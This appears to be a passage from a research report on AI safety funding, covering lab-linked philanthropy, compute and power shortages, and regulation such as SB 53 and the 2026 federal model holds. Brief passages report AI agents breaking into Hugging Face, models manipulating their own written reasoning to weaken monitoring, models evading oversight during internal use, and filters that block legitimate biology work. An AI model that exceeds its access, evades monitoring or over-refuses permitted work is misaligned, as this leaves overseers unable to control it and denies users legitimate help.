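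New donors could reduce this concentration, but their money would depend on AI companies' share prices. The biggest new source is Anthropic. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three parts to its giving. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic contributes up to three more for each share pledged. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges are not legally binding and, according to the prospectus, can be revoked.

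Excluding the founders' pledges, the shares were worth about $144 billion on 23 November, when the price was $87.64. Fortune reported in December that the price had risen by the 4th to about 45% above the $83 offer price, which would make the same shares worth about $197 billion. The increase over those eleven days was nearly 30 times all the outside funding for AI safety expected in 2026.

Nobody knows how much of this will reach safety research. One percent of the November value would be $1.4 billion, or $144 million a year if the donors spread it over ten years. The gifts Canelakes lists so far include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, $50 million for charities around San Francisco and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but none is a grant for alignment research.

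The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants, but US law sets no deadline for spending the money in the fund. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to safety organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

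The OpenAI Foundation has moved faster in 2026, after giving very little in earlier years. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, almost all of it through a programme for community groups. At the end of that year it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

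Since then the foundation has approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. These figures cover all its causes, including medical research. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was preparing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. Model safety is one of four subjects in that programme, and Zaremba does not give its share. If the grants were split equally, model safety would receive about $33 million, less than Coefficient Giving commits in a typical month of 2026.

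One billion dollars is 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. Its slow start is partly defensible, because Coefficient Giving took more than ten years to reach $1 billion a year, and a new foundation that tried to spend eight times as much would probably waste a lot of it. But if the foundation shares the view of many at OpenAI that extremely capable AI is close, waiting is harder to justify for AI safety than for most causes.

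Donors also need people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. A recruiting post from its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has a reason to make the job sound important, but as a rough guide, the figure implies that directing another $1.4 billion a year would take about 47 more grantmakers. They would come from the same small group of people who might otherwise do the research.

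Relying on AI fortunes has one advantage over relying on cryptocurrency. If AI companies keep growing, donors will have more money when safety research is most urgent, and if the companies' shares collapse, the labs will probably slow down too. This protection is incomplete, because existing models would still need study after a crash and safety groups would lose staff they had spent years training. A lab with signed contracts for chips could also keep training models for some time after its former employees had stopped giving.

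### Researchers who need the labs

Outside research is most valuable when researchers can tell a company something unwelcome. This is harder when they need the company's money, access to its models or, later, a job there.

OpenAI has given the clearest assurance about money. Its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project lets the fund support more projects but does not influence which ones it chooses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the grant, and the AI Security Institute selects the projects. OpenAI also gave a good reason for the arrangement, that outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any company's plans.

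The design of the fund supports this assurance. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money, so the programme could survive without it, and researchers do not have to ask OpenAI for anything. The separation is incomplete, however, because the advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who also sits on OpenAI's board, alongside academics and the head of Redwood Research. Experts in a small field are bound to have such connections, and excluding them all would make the advice worse. The institute could still help by publishing who assessed each proposal and who withdrew because of a conflict of interest.

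The assurance also covers only the selection of projects in one round. Researchers may still be influenced by the thought that a harsh paper about OpenAI could make the next contribution smaller.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Its plans for model safety include support for independent testing, and OpenAI's models are among the most important to test. Almost all the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a finding that stopped a major release could reduce the money available for future grants. The foundation could limit this problem by giving testers several years of funding in advance and taking no say over what they publish.

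Other funders have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, but a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round, but he also supports legal limits on AI development that most labs would dislike. A financial interest doesn't determine what a donor will fund, but it gives researchers a reason to want funders with different interests, most obviously governments.

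Lab employees also choose some of the grants. Manifund reports that many of its best regrantors have worked at labs, and it now wants them to contribute some of their own money. They know the research well and can spot a promising unknown researcher before a foundation does. But if they mostly fund projects that make sense to people inside a lab, the field could lose the ideas that OpenAI says it wants outsiders to explore.

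Access to a lab's internal systems is harder to share than money. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026, gives outside researchers a stipend, computing support, API credits and mentors from its staff, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows can therefore test how a released model behaves, but not examine the training or internal activity that made it behave that way. A company has good security reasons for this limit, especially after the incidents of 2026, but it also means that OpenAI decides which questions outsiders can answer about OpenAI. The fuller access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to a few outside evaluators would help more, if the evaluators can publish their findings.

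Grant money also flows back to the labs. Resolution plans to use AI models for part of its theoretical work, and other groups increasingly do the same. If those models come from frontier labs, a safety group becomes a customer of the companies it studies, and a change in prices or terms of use could interrupt its research.

The prospect of a job at a lab can also influence what outside researchers study. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The labs offer the best models, the most chips and shares that can make an employee rich. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for universities and charities, but admits that it cannot match the labs' shares. A young researcher at a university who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason to choose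 subjects that interest Anthropic.

When a safety researcher moves into a lab, fewer people are left to check the labs from outside, and students lose a teacher. The research itself is not lost if the person continues it there with better equipment. The loss would be greater if they ended up working on products.

Anthropic's share sale could lead some employees to leave for safety work outside the labs. An engineer who can sell several million dollars of shares in 2027 no longer needs a lab's salary and can afford to work for a nonprofit or start one. Coefficient Giving is already looking for such people through Project Tailwind, which funds founders of new safety organisations, and it thinks many lab employees could achieve more by leaving. Former employees would bring knowledge of how frontier models are made that no university can teach. They would also have friends at their old employer,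 confidentiality agreements with it and perhaps a large holding of its shares.

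## How shortages of electricity and chips reach safety research

A budget for computing power is only useful if there are chips to rent, and chips need a data centre with enough electricity. When a grid connection arrives late, the data centre opens late and a lab has fewer working chips than it planned. Its managers then divide those chips among customers, training and research, and safety researchers can end up with fewer. Shortages can affect safety researchers outside the labs even earlier, by raising the price of renting chips. But shortages also slow capability research, which could help safety research keep up.

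### From the grid to a working chip

According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic forecast in 2025 that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2028, when training a single frontier model would take a 5 GW data centre. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic was asking the government for federal land, simpler environmental reviews and faster development of power lines, so it had a reason to make the need look urgent.

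On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic's prospectus lists delayed power connections and shortages of chips and equipment among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Neither the orders nor the risk warning shows how long a typical project is delayed.

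Many of the AI chips already sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six. The idle 4 to 8 million would be at least twice OpenAI's total supply. Some of the delay is ordinary installation time, so the gap doesn't measure the power shortage.

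Better chips make a power shortage less severe. Epoch AI's figures imply that each gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity ran about 640,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 920,000 a year later. A lab that can't get more electricity can therefore gain compute by replacing old chips with newer ones, if it can buy them.

### Who has the chips

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

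| Lab | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The industry is growing so fast that these figures are already old. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. SpaceXAI has since rented some of its capacity to Anthropic, so the gaps between labs have probably changed the most, while the order at the bottom of the table has probably changed the least.

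Anthropic's contracts show how far ahead a lab has to buy. Most of the amounts below come from a draft prospectus that CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes. The SpaceX figure is from the later public version, as reported by Hindustan Times.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Not stated | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
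| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice, according to the draft |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
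| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not stated | Expected supply of computing capacity |

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion in the draft prospectus to roughly $800 billion in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because they draw on different versions of the prospectus and count different commitments. None of these totals measures the chips available today. For example, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement in April for several gigawatts of Google's chips but doesn't expect them to start operating until 2027.

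### Where safety research could lose

When chips are scarce, researchers who rent them pay more. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% during 2026, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A university group with $120,000 could buy 60,000 chip-hours at $2 each. At $2.60, it could buy about 46,000, nearly a quarter less, even though no one has cut its budget. Groups with time on a public supercomputer are better protected from price increases.

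Inside a lab, managers may take chips from safety research to serve customers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has consistently had more demand than it could meet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company does not disclose how it decides how to divide this compute.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how tempting it would be to move computing power from safety work to customers. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. Tom's Hardware estimates that it spent at least $5.9 billion more on compute for training, research and internal use. Safety work used about $356 million of that if it received 6%, the share Anthropic measured for research and development in one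 week of July. At the same ratio of revenue to spending, customers might have paid $2.4 billion for that computing power, equal to 15% of Anthropic's revenue. The real loss of revenue would probably be smaller, because this estimate assumes that the chips are interchangeable and that enough customers were waiting at current prices.

Despite the shortage, Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first period and at most 27% in the second. If safety work did receive $356 million in the first half of 2026, compute spending on safety could have fallen only if safety's share a year earlier had been above about 30%. That is hard to believe, so the shortage probably limited the growth of Anthropic's safety research without shrinking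 it.

But a lab that turns customers away to keep chips for research does so partly to build a model that will earn more next year, which is a reason to protect capability research more than most safety work. Safety teams also have so few chips that a small shortage could take a large share of them. Suppose a lab with 500,000 research chips, 30,000 of them for safety, has to give up 10,000. If every team loses the same proportion, safety loses 600 chips. If managers take all 10,000 from safety, it loses a third of its supply. Exempting safety would raise the loss to other research only from 2% to 2.1%, so a lab can protect safety research from a modest shortage with little effect on its other research.

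Anthropic could later have more computing power than it needs. About 80% of the $518 billion in its draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If demand disappoints, the company will have little spare cash, and its safety teams might get computing power easily but struggle to hire people to use it.

### Where it could gain

Cutting compute by the same percentage for both should slow capability research more than safety research if safety depends more on people. With the exponents used earlier for compute, 0.45 for capability and an assumed 0.2 for safety, losing 20% of the chips would reduce capability progress by about 10% and safety progress by about 4%. Safety researchers would have more time to study each generation of models before the next. For the labs' own systems, whether more expensive compute helps also depends on whether the safety tax is above the threshold in Jensen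 and colleagues' model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general AI progress. For instance, reading a model's written reasoning became useful for monitoring only after researchers built models that reason in writing. This is a reason to expect less of a gain, since a shortage that delayed the next such advance could also delay the safety methods that come with it. The argument applies less to research on existing models, which already have plenty of unexplained behaviour to study.

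### What has been observed

None of these accounts contains direct evidence that a shortage of power or chips has cut safety research. The closest case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, but Fortune's sources described the refused chip requests as a choice about priorities and did not blame a lack of electricity. Chips were scarce at the time, which presumably made refusals more likely, but OpenAI might have given any extra chips to ChatGPT.

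Anthropic's draft prospectus confirms that safety research competes with model development for compute, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but this doesn't show who lost compute or how much. OpenAI reported that its number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since January 2025. This is weak evidence about safety teams, because the figure covers all kinds of researchers and people can run more experiments by making each one smaller, but it does make a general collapse in research unlikely.

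Rental prices have risen, customer demand has gone unmet and, in 2024, requests were refused. The claim that power shortages reduce safety research is an inference from these observations. It is strongest for outside groups, because a fixed budget rents less computing power when prices rise. For teams inside labs, it depends on what managers decide.

### When safety limits development

In 2026, safety concerns also limited labs' use of chips they already had. OpenAI paused some training in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, Altman told Heath that these included a significant amount of compute and many researchers, though he gave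 no figures.

Pachocki wrote in September that he expected AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and conversations that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki concluded that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

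He still credits computing power with driving most progress, and he did not claim in the essay that monitoring already limits progress as much. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" in the same month. A lab may have too few chips for all its experiments and still be unwilling to start its largest run. A power shortage takes chips away from everyone, including safety teams, but postponing a training run for safety reasons can free chips for the people trying to make it safe. Safety teams also do not always come last when something is scarce, since OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first.

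### How much electricity safety research uses

No lab in these accounts reports measured electricity use for its safety experiments, but OpenAI's can be roughly estimated from its 1.9 GW of capacity, assuming that all of it runs constantly at full load, that electricity use is proportional to compute, and that half goes to serving customers and half to research. Final training runs are assumed to take 10% of the research half, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, and safety is assumed to take 6% of that half, the share Anthropic measured at its own company.

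| Use | Power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 950 megawatts (MW) | 50% |
| Research other than safety | 798 MW | 42% |
| Final training runs | 95 MW | 5% |
| Safety research | 57 MW | 3% |

Safety research would use 9.5 MW if it received 1% of research compute and 190 MW if it received 20%. 57 MW is enough to power about 45,000 American homes. But OpenAI added 1.3 GW during 2025, so cancelling 57 MW of safety research would free only as much power as the company added every 16 days on average.

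Running safeguards could take more electricity than safety research does. If OpenAI used half of its research power for inference, and monitoring that inference added 20% to the power it needed, the monitoring would take another 95 MW.

The electricity needed for a single experiment varies widely. OpenAI's power capacity works out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 58 chip-hours used to train the sparse autoencoder in the earlier example would take 64 kilowatt-hours, about two days of electricity for an average American home. Training five autoencoders at each of 126 sites would take 40 megawatt-hours, as much as OpenAI uses to serve customers for two and a half minutes. A test with 10,000 prompts of 5,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about 31 kilowatt-hours at 10% utilisation.

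By comparison, a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 25% utilisation would use about 124 gigawatt-hours, or as much electricity as serving customers uses in just over five days. Safety researchers who need to repeat large training runs would use far more electricity than those who test finished models, a difference that the 57 MW estimate does not show.

### Power pledges and limits on data centres

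Politicians have focused on who pays for the electricity and whether companies should build more data centres. In February 2026 Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Oracle and OpenAI would sign a White House pledge on 4 March to "build, bring, or buy their own power supply for new AI data centers". Companies that supply their own power may wait less for the grid, but the cost could raise the price of chip-hours. Transformer's brief description of the pledge mentions no exemption for research.

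Anthropic was not on that list, but in February it promised to bring new generation online, use less power at times of peak demand and pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to IBTimes UK. It has not yet decided how to handle capacity it leases in existing data centres. Cutting power at peak times would probably interrupt research before it interrupted service to customers, because experiments can wait until the evening. The loss should be small, since a research team that stopped for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its time.

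Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that in June Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a much stronger measure, a national moratorium on AI data centres. Hashim does not give the terms, so it is unclear whether the proposal would stop projects already under construction or exempt research. If it covered only new projects, existing chips would keep running and labs might not notice much effect for a year or more, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

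After that, labs would have to compete harder for existing chips. The five labs in the table probably used less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they would have plenty more to bid for, and universities would struggle to match their offers. A moratorium meant to slow the labs could therefore hurt outside safety researchers first.

Local limits have a narrower effect. A refused permit or a lawsuit can stop one site, but a company with enough money can look for another, so the usual result is probably delay and extra cost. Anthropic lists these obstacles in its prospectus among the causes of late power connections.

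Exempting safety research from any of these limits would be difficult because the same chips can run safety experiments and serve customers. A regulator would have to exempt particular workloads and check that they were safety research, perhaps with labelled logs like those Dean and Larsen propose. Reserving 3% of a lab's power for safety would take little from the lab's other work, but an exemption without a limit would give the lab a strong reason to label more of its work as safety research.

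## How laws and government decisions change safety spending

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Laws like this can force companies to pay for safety work that competition would otherwise lead them to cut, or they can take up safety staff's time with reports. Governments also affected safety work in 2026 by holding back new models, and competition law limits the agreements rival labs can make with each other.

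Nobody has measured safety spending both before and after SB 53. Anthropic's first published figure for safety compute covers a week in July 2026, six months after the law took effect, and there is no matching figure for 2025. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so their effect cannot be studied yet. The claims about spending below are mostly inferred from the text of the rules and from how companies have behaved.

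### What the rules make companies pay for

SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), their frameworks must describe how they set and test danger thresholds, protect their models from theft, and manage the risks of using their models internally. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical incidents within 15 days.

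The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A safety team working on any of these can now cite a legal duty when it asks for chips, unlike a team studying users' emotional attachment to a chatbot.

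SB 53 sets no minimum budget and lets each company choose its own thresholds. Companies were also already doing much of the work it requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Nine of them had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. SB 53 therefore caused less extra spending than the total cost of complying with it.

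SB 53 does little to stop companies from abandoning these practices later, though doing so might have made it worth having. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training unilaterally. Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose list of complaints thezvi reproduces, called this document weaker and objected that nothing in it binds Anthropic on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the law gives companies a good reason to promise less, because they break it if they don't keep their own promises.

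New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish a framework and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that has done the work for California should be able to reuse most of it.

Illinois went further by requiring an outside check, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must assess whether the company followed the rules and whether the senior staff responsible had enough authority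 to enforce them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws do because its compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The passage METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company therefore has to work out how to recognise a danger before its model poses it, which is closer to research than most of what the American laws require. The requirement also resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its next safety level before any model reached the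 current one, which the company did not fully keep.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Its four layers are internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed on deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could choose a lenient auditor or an undemanding method.

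| Rule | Dates | Work the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Framework; risk summaries for new models and internal use; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure statement and fee from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit, in addition to duties like California's |
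| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supporting duties that began in August 2025 | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached |
| White House Accord | Internal team and auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Monitoring controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and board oversight |

All of these rules create work in testing, monitoring, security or reporting, but none requires a company to fund open-ended research, such as studies of how models form goals.

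### What compliance costs

The best-known dispute about the cost of AI rules concerned an early draft of the EU AI Act. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that takes money from technology companies, put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the European Commission's cost study and so had their own work to defend, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had misused their figures. They said the main costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and that their highest figure was for companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

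The argument was about systems such as hiring software, so the €31 billion figure doesn't measure costs at frontier labs. The same mistake is easy to make there, though. Attributing the whole cost of Anthropic's or OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests to SB 53 would overstate the law's cost, because both companies ran such tests before it existed.

An audit under SB 315 is a clearer case because the law creates a new expense. If ten auditors each worked 500 hours at $500 an hour (all invented figures), the audit would cost $2.5 million, or about 0.007% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, it would cost about 0.5% of revenue. Staff time spent helping the auditors might double the cost, but the expense would still be minor for either company.

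The penalties are small as well. Illinois can impose fines of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Anthropic earned that much about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially now that it has shareholders who can sue.

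Finding good auditors may be harder than paying them. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that Illinois would make private firms judge AI safety without national standards or certification. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is fair. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, but there are no such standards for deciding whether a test would have caught a deceptive model. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but to judge whether those were the right tests, they will need people who might otherwise be doing safety research.

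### Whether compliance takes people from research

No lab has published records of how many staff it moved from research to compliance because of a law. In November 2026, Anthropic moved a hundred or more employees, mostly from capability work to safety and security, because of its own decision to slow down.

The size of any loss depends on who does the required work. Lawyers and policy staff can write most of a framework, but they need researchers to explain test results, and someone who understands the models has to assess the risks of internal use four times a year. If each assessment took five researchers three weeks, they would take 60 researcher-weeks a year, or a little more than one full-time job. That would be hardly noticeable in a team of 100 but a serious loss for a team of five, which is one reason to exempt small developers.

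Repeated testing could take much more time than reporting. A lab that releases a model every few weeks has to assess each one, and the people who can design a good test for sabotage are often the ones who could study why models attempt it. The tests are due by the release date, so they come before the research. Labs had this problem before the laws, though the laws may have made it worse.

Compliance can also create demand for research. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight. Anthropic has warned that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment, so an honest description may need methods that don't exist yet. Whether a lab funds their development depends on what regulators accept, since its lawyers could write a vague description without new research.

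Evidence from environmental law gives some support to the more hopeful view. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer compared US manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 1%, its research and development spending later rose by about 0.15%. At that rate, an industry whose compliance costs doubled would spend about 11% more on research ($2^{0.15} \approx 1.11$). Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence that patents also rose, so it is unclear whether the extra spending led to more inventions.

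This applies only partly to AI. Jaffe and Palmer measured all research, including work unrelated to pollution. If AI laws had the same effect, a lab's total research budget could rise while its safety share stayed the same or fell. Factories could also hire more engineers from a large labour market, whereas labs are short of both chips and experienced safety researchers. Finally, inspectors can measure pollution, so regulators can set limits that companies must find a way to meet, which rewards useful inventions. A company that only has to describe its approach to AI safety can comply without inventing anything.

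### The federal holds of 2026

The US government put much more money at risk when it restricted access to models. In June 2026 it stopped Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public. Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, and OpenAI divided the model into restricted tiers.

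The holds made evidence that a model was safe more valuable. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $627 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a new model would have raised sales by 20%, each week of delay cost about $125 million in lost sales. Anthropic's compute for safety research cost roughly $14 million a week over the same period, if its share was the 6% that the company measured in July. An extra week's worth of safety compute would therefore have paid for itself if it raised the chance of ending a hold one week earlier by about 11 percentage points.

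A company could make that calculation only if it knew which evidence would persuade the government. According to Hashim, officials had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release, and GPT-5.6 was delayed partly to give them time to finish their own system of tests. Without a clear standard, a lab might gain more from hiring a lobbyist than from running another experiment.

The holds also gave labs a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 after deciding that its capabilities were similar to those that had caused trouble for Anthropic. A lab that finds and reports a dangerous capability may lose weeks of sales, which it might have avoided with weaker tests. This incentive is smaller when the government runs its own tests, and it would be smaller still if a good safeguard could end a hold quickly.

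Anthropic's earlier caution did not protect it either. Amodei said that the company had Mythos-class models in February but limited them to selected partners until June while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimated that this probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months, though this is his account of his own company's sacrifice. The models were unavailable again weeks after the wider release, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped that governments would reward restraint.

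Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos probably harmed some safety research directly, because outside researchers who were testing the models could not continue during that time. Hashim mentions reports that analysts at the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos. The legal technology company Legion sued the government over the restrictions, calling the harm to its business "existential". A safety group in the middle of a study would have faced the same problem and had less money for a lawsuit.

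In August the government replaced these improvised decisions with a voluntary system in which companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of review before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Labs can plan for a known limit more easily than for an open-ended hold, and they can prepare a launch during the review. But the government has not published the framework, and a source familiar with it told Nolan that it does not clearly define which models it covers.

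Under one reported condition, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. This would keep a lab from using an untested model to build the next one, and Anthropic's planned 14-day wait has a similar purpose. But if the limit also applies to safety researchers, they would lose up to a month with the model they most need to study, just before its public release. Exempting them would be simple, since the government already plans to log access in detail.

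The holds may have led labs to introduce some of the extra testing and monitoring they added in the second half of 2026. But the break-in at Hugging Face came to light only weeks after the holds, and the labs gave it as the reason for much of that work. The figures that companies have published are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Careful firms and large firms

A rule that applies to every lab can protect careful labs from losing business to less careful ones. Amodei says that Anthropic's strict filters against biological weapons block enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists. If the law required every lab to use equally strict filters, Anthropic would stop losing business for this reason, and its rivals would have to pay for research to make filters more accurate. Race models contain a more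 general version of this argument. But the state laws set no minimum standard for filters, so they don't yet offer this protection.

The opposite worry is that large companies want rules because small ones cannot afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that companies asking for regulation along with an exemption from competition law were seeking "barriers to entry". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported a similar complaint from Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere, a smaller competitor of the labs he was criticising.

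OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, which suggests it expected little trouble complying. thezvi also describes a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a significant amount of state law.

Privacy law provides good evidence that rules can unintentionally help large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched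 most closely.

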